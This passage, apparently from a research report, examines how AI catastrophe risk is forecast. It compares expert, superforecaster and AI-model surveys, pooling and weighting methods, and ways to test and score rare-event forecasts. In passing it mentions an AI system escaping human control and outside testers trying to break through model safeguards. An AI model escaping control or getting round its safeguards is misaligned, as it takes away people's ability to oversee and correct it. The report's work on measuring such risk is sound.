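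Participants in the tournament estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause more than 10% of humanity to die within a five-year period. The median was 12% among the AI experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters. For AI causing human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The groups were still far apart after months of discussion.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed partly because they had different views on whether very advanced AI would arrive at all. A survey after the tournament told participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was then six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

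The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel whose members answered the 2026 survey mentioned in earlier sections. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, whom the organisers chose because policymakers would be likely to consult them. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. In May and June 2026, the panel answered a question much like the tournament's, first without conditions and then for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

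The newest method is to ask AI models similar questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median of four leading models' answers. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the system runs weekly, and each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short rationale.

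| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 30 AI experts (2022) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT, 88 superforecasters (2022) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts (2026) | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, four AI models (September 2026) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These figures are all medians for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity. The LEAP experts' medians for 2050 and 2100 were less than half the tournament experts', even though AI had advanced a great deal in the four years between the two forecasts. The most likely explanation is that the two groups contained different kinds of people. Thirty experts who spent months in a tournament about existential risk may well have been more worried than a panel of prominent economists and computer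 scientists.

AIRO's figures are close to those of the tournament's AI experts. This could be a coincidence, but models that search the web before answering can find the tournament's results. AIRO's four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, and neither of those can exceed 7.5%, so the three highest forecasts must all have been at least 4.5%.

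Superforecasters sometimes give higher probabilities than experts. On LEAP's question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, their median was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

The much higher figures in the Delphi survey from MIT and the University of Queensland are for a different event. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

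If nobody took extra precautions, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for "dangerous capabilities" (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). If companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

A tenth of humanity is about 800 times the survey's threshold of a million deaths. Financial losses above $100 billion or "authoritarian lock-in" could also meet that threshold. MIT FutureTech, which published the scale, says experts had to use the highest level reached by any type of harm. But Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as roughly 20% odds that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people. This omits the financial and political harms that could also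 meet the threshold.

### Checking whether the figures fit together

Forecasts of events that haven't happened can still be tested for coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability. One rule is that an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. LEAP's median expert forecasts follow this rule for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, with 2% for one caused by AI by 2050 and 4.2% for one from any cause.

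LEAP's median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% chance of it happening by 2050 gives about 15% by 2031. The Delphi survey covered single events that killed a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Any such event would also meet LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, so it shouldn't be more likely than LEAP's event. Yet the Delphi average for dangerous capabilities alone was 21.5%, with a slightly earlier deadline.

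The gap looks wider when all 24 risks are included. If they were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or 89%. But Saeri and colleagues, who did not ask for a combined probability, say the outcomes are probably correlated. The risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists inequality as a separate risk and also includes increased inequality in its definition of power centralization. If every catastrophe fell under all 24 headings, the combined probability could be as low as 21.5%.

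That is still higher than 15%, for several possible reasons. The Delphi survey counts the collapse of democracy or privacy even if nobody dies. Its figures are averages, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, while LEAP's are medians. Its experts might also have added up gradual losses, whereas LEAP asked about an event. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports LEAP's median forecasts as $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even with slow AI progress. At that pace, losses over the five years to 2030 would exceed $150 billion. If AI were responsible for most of them, a Delphi panelist could call the result catastrophic without imagining any single disaster. The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures don't clearly contradict each other, but one survey's figures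 can't be substituted for the other's.

LEAP's overall forecast should also be an average of its forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely the scenarios are. In 2025, the panel's average answers gave rapid progress 23% and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario in between. If m is the chance of catastrophe by 2050 in the moderate scenario, then

0.28 × 1% + 0.23 × 5% + 0.49 × m = 2%

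This makes m about 1.2%, only slightly above the slow scenario's 1%. That is possible, but it would mean nearly all the extra danger comes from the most extreme kind of progress. This is only a rough check, because it mixes averages with medians and combines answers from different years.

The scenario weights may not be probabilities. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that experts had to estimate what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected panelists to disagree about how to describe it could truthfully answer 60% for the moderate scenario and 20% for each of the other two.

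AIRO's forecasts are coherent only if the danger will soon rise steeply. The models' forecasts are 0.01% for an AI catastrophe in the next 12 months and 0.47% for one by the end of 2030. For both to be right, the average yearly risk after the first year must be about 14 times the first year's risk. The forecasts from LEAP's experts imply a fairly steady risk of 0.06% to 0.09% a year until 2100.

AI models often break the rules of probability when they answer related questions separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election, where the chance that a candidate wins by at least 5% of the vote can't exceed the chance of a win by at least 1%. The researchers trained a second model to read the first model's reasoning on a group of related questions and reconcile the answers. This reduced violations by 82% to 90% and improved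 accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, by 9.3%. However, simply telling a language model to make the forecasts consistent removed every violation but made the forecasts 4% less accurate.

### What distorts small probabilities

If someone believes a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, a careless answer can be at most 0.1 percentage points too low but almost 100 points too high. Careless answers therefore push the average up. Suppose that 95 out of 100 respondents correctly report their belief of 0.1%, while the other five misread the question and answer 50%. The average will be about 2.6%, or 26 times what nearly everyone believes, while the median will still be 0.1%.

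The answer format also affects the estimates. If a survey accepts only whole percentages, a respondent who believes 0.3% has to enter either 0%, which calls the event impossible, or 1%, which more than triples the estimate. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001% for extinction by 2030, which such a survey couldn't record. Asking for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", makes very small probabilities easier to express, but a misplaced zero still changes the answer tenfold.

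In the Delphi survey, an expert with no idea how bad the harm would be might have split the 100 points equally among the five levels. That would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the average for the two highest risks. With ten levels, the same expert would put 10% on the worst. It isn't known how many panelists answered this way, but the Delphi figures would be more convincing if a scale with a different number of levels gave similar results.

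Respondents may also stay close to any number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. LEAP panelists forecast how much of Americans' working time generative AI would assist in 2030. They saw a current figure of 2%, from an early version of a paper. The later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast was 18%, and it might have been higher if the panel had seen the newer number. Leaving out all figures isn't always better, because people who don't know how common something is will bring in a number of their own. Researchers can test for anchoring by giving different starting figures to randomly chosen halves of the panel and comparing the answers.

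The Delphi method creates anchors deliberately. In the second and third rounds, panelists saw how everyone else had answered, with their own earlier answers filled in. This helps people who misunderstood the question correct themselves, but it can also move the group's answers closer together without adding any information.

Finally, the result depends on who agrees to take part. Saeri and colleagues could track two of their four recruitment channels. They invited 826 people through these, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other experts nominated themselves through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

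Differences in response rates can leave a survey's median unchanged up to a point and then shift it abruptly. Suppose that a tenth of the people in a field put the risk at 20% and the rest put it at 1%, so the average across the field is 2.9%. If the worried people are three times as likely to respond, they will make up a quarter of the sample, and the average will rise to about 5.8% while the median stays at 1%. But if 40% of the field is worried, the same difference in response rates will make them two thirds of the sample and move the median from 1% to 20%.

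### Weighting experts by test questions

If some experts judge uncertainty better than others, their answers should count for more. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that measures how well each expert does this, using test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should see a 5% chance that the true value is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

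Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect the truth to fall below the low value once, between the low and middle values nine times, between the middle and high values nine times, and above the high value once. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would stray at least this far from the expected pattern by luck. To calculate it, the analyst finds

2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

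where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers in each of the four ranges, p is the expected share, and Σ means adding up over the four ranges. The analyst then compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard reference for this kind of test.

If the correct answers fall into an expert's four ranges 2, 8, 8 and 2 times, the expert gets a result of about 1.8 and a calibration score of about 0.62. A very overconfident expert, with 5 correct answers in each range, gets about 20.4 and a score of about 0.00014. Cooke multiplies this score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. The second score usually varies much less, so the overconfident expert gets almost no weight. The organiser can also exclude experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cutoff.

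Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used the method in 2019 to forecast how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, compared equal and performance-based weights. For the high-warming case in 2050, equal weights gave a median of 120 mm, and performance-based weights gave a similar figure.

For AI catastrophe, the organiser has to find suitable test questions. Experts could forecast next year's cybercrime losses, the number of serious AI incidents, or how well a new model will do on a set of hacking tasks. Their answers would show which experts give ranges that are too narrow. But someone who predicts test scores very well could still judge poorly whether humans could regain control of an escaped AI system.

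Short tests also can't show who is right about very small probabilities. Suppose one expert gives each of 20 independent dangers a 1% chance of causing an accident this year, and another gives each 0.1%. The chance of a year with no accidents is then 82% by the first expert's estimates and 98% by the second's, so a year without accidents would be only weak evidence that the second expert is right.

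### Language models as panelists

Panels of human experts are slow and expensive, so SaferAI used an AI model in place of experts for eight of the nine cyberattack scenarios in its study. To examine how well such substitutes work, Lorenz and Fritz had a language model play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In the full procedure, another instance of the model summarised the experts' arguments without attributing them, and the five simulated experts then revised their estimates.

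Nobody knows the true answers to most questions in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on questions with known answers. The panel predicted how often a particular AI agent would succeed at a set of hacking tasks, given the results of other agents. The two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the predictions became nearly useless, so they evidently depended on information the models had already learned about the systems.

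The models were worse at estimating how far off they might be. The ranges they gave for plausible values contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

The next comparison was with two panels of cybersecurity specialists, who had estimated the chance that criminals would succeed in developing malware with the help of AI systems of different abilities. The panels' average answers differed by 16.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one panel. This is encouraging, but because the panels disagreed so much, agreeing with one of them is only weak evidence that GPT-5.1 was right.

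The language models and human experts disagreed most about quantities far from anything yet observed. In the ice-sheet study, the two models gave medians of about 65 mm for the high-warming case in 2050, roughly half the human figure. Their medians for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. An AI catastrophe is also far from anything observed, so good results on hacking tasks provide limited support for using language models to forecast one.

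A panel of AI models does make it easier to find faults in a question. In SaferAI's scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies, the models' estimates of the ransom were much lower than the human estimates. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the ransom is $550,000. The question was meant to be about victims who paid, but most of the AI panelists had multiplied these numbers and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. A human panel could make the same mistake, but reconvening it to find out would be much harder.

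Asking one model to play several roles isn't equivalent to asking several experts. In the ransomware study's first round, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists had seen the summary, the difference between the five roles nearly disappeared, falling to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from first-round answers and differences between models. AIRO's use of four models is an advantage here, though two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

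### Pooling several forecasts into one

Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. *Pooling* means combining their forecasts into one, and the three most common methods give different answers. The mean is 7.0%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds is 1.3%.

To get the last figure, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.25. The cube root of their product is 0.0136. Converting this result back to a probability gives 0.0136 / 1.0136, or 1.3%.

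The next table shows what happens when one person's forecast changes.

| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 20% | 8.4% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.14% |

The highest forecast accounts for about 95% of the mean in the first row. If the most sceptical person's forecast drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls almost tenfold. If any forecast is exactly zero, so is the geometric mean. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, which limits the influence of wild answers but also of well-informed people in a minority.

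Supporters of the geometric mean point out that it gives the same result whether the analyst pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose everyone observes a warning sign that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if not. Each person's odds should then rise tenfold. The geometric mean rises to 12% in either order. The arithmetic mean rises to 43% if the analyst pools first, but to only 27% if each person updates first.

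The discrepancy arises because pooling again with equal weights ignores what the warning sign reveals about the forecasters. If exactly one of the three people has the right view and the analyst doesn't know which, the person who said 20% deserves more weight after the sign appears, because that person expected such a sign more than the others did. Including that extra weight gives 43%.

If an analyst considers the three people equally likely to be right, the mean is therefore the correct predictive probability, for the same reason as when one forecaster averages over their own uncertainty. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are interpreting the same evidence and their errors roughly cancel in log odds. The AI debate seems closer to the first case, because the two sides hold different views of how the technology will behave. But the analyst doesn't have to give those views equal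 weight. Averaging the two groups' medians from the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, 20% and 0.12%, gives about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. The 10% figure depends on giving the worried group half the weight, and the study can't justify that choice because the researchers set the group sizes by recruiting eleven people for each side.

The mean also keeps related forecasts coherent. If each person's probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress add up to 100%, so will the means, but the medians may not. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues used means for LEAP's scenario question, although they used medians for most others. Readers have to check which one a survey reports. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that when 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction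 or a similarly permanent loss of human power, their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

All three methods assume that the forecasts contain much the same information. If each forecaster had separate evidence, the combined forecast could reasonably be higher or lower than any individual forecast, as with some of the belief-function rules described earlier.

### Disagreement between people and doubt within them

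A single pooled number doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are each unsure. Murphy and colleagues measured both for the LEAP questions where panelists gave a range of possible values. They used the same law that split Forecaster B's uncertainty into chance and ignorance:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

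Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 15% of work hours and another expects 25%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 5², or 25. The forecasts are each 5 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 25. Half of the total variance therefore comes from uncertainty within the forecasts and half from the difference between them.

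The real figures were almost the same. Across the panel's first three surveys, 49% of the variance came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. A reader who saw only the spread of their best guesses would miss about half of the variance.

Separating each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts doesn't separate chance from ignorance. An expert's own uncertainty can contain both, and two experts can disagree about either the facts or the size of a chance process. The LEAP figures come from questions about quantities such as electricity use and test scores, so they shouldn't be applied to the panel's forecast of catastrophe. A panelist who gives a 2% probability of catastrophe could be in the position of either Forecaster A or Forecaster B. Finding out which would require asking panelists for a range around their probability as well.

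Kauk did ask for such a range, in a survey of 241 language models from 33 developers. The models answered the same question as the 1,321 researchers, which had no deadline. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% and 70% for the researchers. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points among the models and 23 among the researchers.

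The models' estimates are much closer together than the researchers', but that doesn't mean they are based on more knowledge. The models were trained on overlapping collections of text, which probably included earlier surveys on this question. Their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters 18% of the time. Kauk thinks the models' answers are probably not independent judgments, and may be something like an average of what people have written, adjusted by the companies' training.

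There is a simple way to see how much shared sources reduce the value of a large panel. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, then averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 241 models have errors with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about ten independent models. If the correlation is 0.5, they are equivalent to only two, and adding thousands more models would never raise that number above two, because the errors they share don't cancel out.

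Nobody can measure this correlation for forecasts of catastrophe, because measuring errors requires known outcomes. It can't be inferred from the spread of the answers either, since all 241 models would agree perfectly if they had copied the same mistaken estimate. Kauk found a narrower spread among newer models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for those released since March 2026 and 5.5 for older ones. The newer models may be better at estimating the risk, or they may have been trained on more of the same text.

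## Testing and scoring forecasts of rare events

Only outcomes can show whether forecasts are any good, however carefully analysts collect and combine the forecasts. A single outcome reveals little, because a 5% forecast allows for the event either happening or not happening. With a series of outcomes, an analyst can *test* a forecast by checking whether those outcomes would be too surprising if the forecast were right, or *score* it against a rival forecast.

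### Declaring the repetitions in advance

Critics of natural-hazard forecasting have argued that it can't be tested because the models contain so much expert opinion. *A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting* (Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan, 2021) quotes one critic who called the results an "artificial amplification of the opinions and ad hoc choices built into the model". According to *Uncertainty and Probability in Natural Hazard Assessment* (Marzocchi and Jordan, 2014), many critics reason that a personal degree of belief can't be tested because nobody can measure it.

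The two seismologists answered in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems* (2014). The tester first chooses an *experimental concept*, a set of past and future observations that they judge exchangeable, given certain explanatory variables. For a town near a volcano, this could be a series of years, each marked 1 if more than a chosen weight of ash fell on the town and 0 if not. By de Finetti's theorem, the tester can then treat the series as having an unknown frequency of 1s. That frequency is the chance in the forecast, and the spread of the experts' beliefs about it is the ignorance.

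The complete forecast implies that the true frequency is like a random draw from the experts' distribution. Marzocchi and Jordan call this the *ontological null hypothesis*, and data can contradict it. To test it, an analyst averages over the distribution to get the probability of every possible record, then adds up the probabilities of all records at least as extreme as the real one. The total is a *p-value*. If it is very small (the usual cutoff is 5%), the analyst rejects the whole forecast, including its account of the experts' ignorance. The test can therefore detect an ontological error even if the analyst hasn't thought of its cause.

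The experimental concept has to come from outside the model. Otherwise a modeller could always excuse a failed forecast by saying that the bad year was a different kind of year. The choice of concept also determines what counts as chance. If the wind blows towards the town mainly in winter, the tester can treat winters and summers as two series with separate frequencies. The volcano hasn't changed, but some of the variation previously counted as chance is now a known difference between seasons.

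Strict Bayesians see little point in such a test. They hold that every model is wrong, so analysts can only compare models with one another. But the best of several models may still be bad, and Marzocchi and Jordan want to know whether a model is accurate enough to rely on for some purpose.

### Earthquakes and volcanoes

Seismologists can test forecasts thoroughly because moderate earthquakes are common. From 2007 to 2018, the international Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability ran competing models for California. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. All the models used the same catalogue of past earthquakes to forecast the next day's earthquakes on the same kind of grid. The modellers gave their code to a test centre, which ran it daily without them, so nobody could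 adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome.

*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 of these models with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. One model forecast 678 earthquakes for the period it was running, and 579 happened. If earthquakes arrived independently at the forecast rate, there would be a 95% chance of a total between about 627 and 729, so this model failed. Only two of the 21 models passed this test. But earthquakes cluster, which makes the totals vary more. When Bayona and colleagues used a distribution with a larger variance to allow for this, all but one of the models passed.

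The second test is fairer because earthquakes do cluster, but passing it is less impressive because a wide range is easier to hit. Every available model underestimated the number of earthquakes on the days when four major bursts of activity began. A model can get the total for a decade roughly right and still give little warning of the decade's worst days.

For rarer hazards, the full test is still mostly a proposal. It requires a suitable experimental concept, a forecast in which the forecasters state their ignorance, and enough independent data. Marzocchi and colleagues knew of no volcano forecast that met all three requirements. They suggest watching many distant volcanoes for a few years instead of one volcano for thousands of years. Watching several towns around the same volcano wouldn't provide independent data, because one eruption could bury them all.

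### Four incidents in twenty quarters

An AI version of the test might use a risk model that gives a 5% chance, each quarter, of an AI incident above a set size. Over five years, four of the 20 quarters contain one. If the chance were exactly 5% and the quarters were independent, the probability of four or more such quarters would be 1.6%, so the tester rejects the forecast.

The forecast may have included some ignorance, however. Analysts often have only a handful of models, each with a weight, and need to turn them into a full distribution. Marzocchi and colleagues do this with a beta distribution that has the same mean m and variance v as the weighted models:

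a + b = m(1 − m) / v − 1, with a = m(a + b)

Three equally weighted models that put the quarterly chance at 0.5%, 3% and 11.5% have a mean of 5% and a variance of 0.0022. The formula gives roughly a = 1 and b = 19, which is equivalent to having seen one incident in 20 earlier quarters. Under this Beta(1,19) distribution, the probability of four or more incidents is

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) = 5.9%

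The forecast is not rejected, even though its average is still 5%. The table adds a third forecaster with the same average but much wider ignorance, who puts more than half of their belief on chances below 0.1% and spreads the rest over higher chances, including very high ones.

| Forecast for each quarter | Chance of four or more incidents in 20 quarters | Incidents in 20 quarters needed to reject it as too low | Clean quarters in a row needed to reject it as too high |
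|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5% | 1.6% | 4 | 59 |
| Beta(1,19) | 5.9% | 5 | 362 |
| Beta(0.1,1.9) | 9.7% | 8 | About 15 trillion |

Seven incidents in five years would not refute the third forecast, even though it gave each quarter only a 5% chance of an incident. The more ignorance a forecaster admits, the harder the forecast is to refute, and with enough ignorance almost no data could refute it. Even moderate ignorance weakens the test. If the true chance is 15% a quarter, three times the average forecast, 20 quarters of data would refute the exact 5% forecast 35% of the time and the Beta(1,19) forecast only 17% of the time.

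A forecast that expresses wide ignorance does score worse when nothing unusual happens. All three forecasters expected an average of one incident in 20 quarters. The exact forecast gave that result a probability of 38%, Beta(1,19) gave it 26%, and the widest forecast gave it 7%. A comparison would favor the exact forecast, although no test would reject any of the three.

The tester also has to use the distribution from before the data came in. A forecaster who updates on the four incidents by Bayes' theorem will move from Beta(1,19) to Beta(5,35), which gives four or more incidents a probability of 26%. The forecast then looks fine because it already takes those incidents into account. Marzocchi and Jordan prefer the original distribution because it makes the test more severe.

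Low forecasts are much easier to refute in one direction than in the other. A forecast of exactly 0.1% a quarter gives at least one incident in 20 quarters a probability of 2%, so a single incident is enough to reject it as too low. Rejecting it as too high would take almost 750 years without an incident. Ignorance is no protection against that first incident. Whatever the spread of belief, the chance of at least one incident can't exceed 20 × 0.1%, or 2%, and a wider spread with the same average pushes it lower. (A tester who checks 50 such forecasts should still expect about one to fail by bad luck.)

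### Which AI events could count as repetitions

The arithmetic works only if the quarters are exchangeable, and for AI they probably aren't. Trout and colleagues estimated that use of the most advanced AI grew about 4.5-fold a year. If that growth continued for five years, the last of the 20 quarters would have more than 1,000 times as much use as the first. A tester could make the trials more alike by defining each one as a fixed amount of use, such as a billion tasks of a similar kind, and by keeping coding agents and chatbots in separate series, as with the winters and summers.

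The record can show that a choice of trials was wrong. In *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models*, Marzocchi and Jordan (2018) explore ways to test experimental concepts themselves. In the AI example, suppose all four incidents happened in the last five quarters. If the order carried no information, the probability of this would be 5 in 4,845, or about 0.1%. The tester should then conclude that the risk is changing, which they couldn't learn from the total of four incidents alone. Similarly, Pauli and Parolai let analysts who are comparing hazard models choose which feature of the record to test, such as its most extreme values.

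Testing forecasts across many places instead of over many years is harder with AI than with volcanoes. A thousand companies that use the same AI model are like towns around a single crater, because one flaw could affect them all. Models from different developers are more like separate volcanoes, but there are few leading developers and they use similar methods.

New releases might be a better choice. For each release, a forecaster could give the probability that users discover a serious, previously unknown kind of misbehaviour within 90 days. Attempts by outside testers to break through a model's safeguards could form another series, if the testers had the same time and resources for each attempt. In either case, someone would have to define a serious failure beforehand and record failures the same way throughout. If a new law required companies to report incidents, for example, the count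 could jump without any change in the risk.

These series could expose a bad forecast of ordinary failures. Nobody can make such a series for catastrophes, so a risk model might pass every available test and still be wrong about the last steps that lead to one.

### Scores that reward honesty

To compare forecasters, analysts use proper scoring rules, which reward honest reporting. The two most common ones grade a forecast q of a yes-or-no event as follows:

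Brier score = (1 − q)² if the event happens, and q² if it doesn't

logarithmic score = ln(q) if the event happens, and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

A lower Brier score is better. Logarithmic scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. To see why the Brier score is proper, take a forecaster who believes p and reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from chance and does not depend on q. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p.

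For rare events, the Brier score's penalty for a wrong probability is tiny. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores worse by an average of only 0.000081 per question. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01, more than 100 times as much. Even when a disaster happens, the Brier score hardly separates the forecasters who thought it unlikely. One who said 1% gets 0.980, and one who said one in a million gets 1.000. The logarithmic score separates them much more, giving −4.6 and −13.8, and it gives minus infinity to anyone who said zero.

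*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes another proper rule, suited to events like earthquakes. The forecaster scores 1 − q whatever happens, plus ln(q) if the event occurs. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the usual score by almost 0.1, but cuts the penalty in an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. This gives forecasters a strong reason to take rare events seriously, but the events are still rare, so a judge has to wait just as long for evidence.

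### How many questions it takes

The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores shows how strongly the record favors one of them. If the difference is ln(20), or about 3, one forecaster gave the whole record 20 times the probability that the other did. Suppose one person says 1% for every question and another says 0.1%. If 1% is right, each question adds an average of

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) = 0.0141

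to the first person's lead. Reaching 20 to 1 therefore takes about 210 independent questions on average. If 0.1% is right, each question adds only 0.0067 to the other person's lead, and it takes about 450.

| The two forecasts | Questions needed if the higher is right | Questions needed if the lower is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% and 1% | 21 | 42 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 210 | 450 |
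| 0.1% and 0.01% | 2,100 | 4,500 |

The first row uses the medians from the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues. The two groups disagree so much that a handful of independent trials would show which forecast was more accurate, but each trial would last until the end of a century, and we have only one world to observe. Questions about smaller dangers are easier to collect, but the groups' forecasts for them may be much closer together.

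These are averages, and a given record can differ from them by chance. Even if 1% is right, there is a 12% chance that none of 210 events happens. The record would then favor the wrong person by about seven to one.

MacKay examined how many questions a forecasting contest needs to distinguish skill from luck. Over 100 questions with true probabilities near 50%, a forecaster who is always off by ten percentage points has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to about 2%. MacKay once won a World Cup forecasting contest at the University of York by an average of 0.002 in the Brier score. By MacKay's own rule of thumb, a margin of about 0.02 is needed to show that the winner was the best forecaster.

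The same approach gives a stricter standard for rare events. If the true probability of each event is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% needs almost 2,000 questions before their expected lead over one who says 0.1% reaches two standard deviations under the Brier score, or about 1,100 under the logarithmic score.

All these numbers assume that the questions are independent, but the answers to many questions about AI will depend on how fast the technology improves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a contestant could exploit such a link. Before the 2024 American election, a forecaster could have picked one winner and answered every political question as if that result were certain. An honest forecaster would have averaged over both results and had less chance of finishing first. A contest on AI risk could likewise reward people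 for answering every question as if rapid progress, or no progress, were certain.

### When averages mislead

Tournaments usually average scores over all their questions, which gives rare events very little influence. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half of 100 questions have a true chance of 50% and half have a true chance of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the 50% questions, and gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but is moderately good at the 50% questions, and gets about 0.1. The second forecaster wins with the lower score, although anyone worried about disasters should prefer the first. Superforecasters' good records on ordinary questions may therefore be weak evidence of their skill at forecasting rare events, unless someone scores those questions separately.

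Calibration can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals electing one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but is far more useful and has the better Brier score. A forecaster who gave every AI danger the same low probability could likewise be well calibrated without helping anyone decide which danger to work on.

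Mistakes in judging whether an event happened matter more for rare events than for common ones. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI system looked up the outcomes of questions. If the true chance of an event is 0.1% and the judges get 1% of answers wrong, about 1.1% of the questions will appear to have come true. A forecaster who said 1% would then score better than one who correctly said 0.1%. Even a 1% error rate would be hard to achieve for forecasts about AI, because people may disagree about whether AI caused an incident.

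### Grading only after disasters

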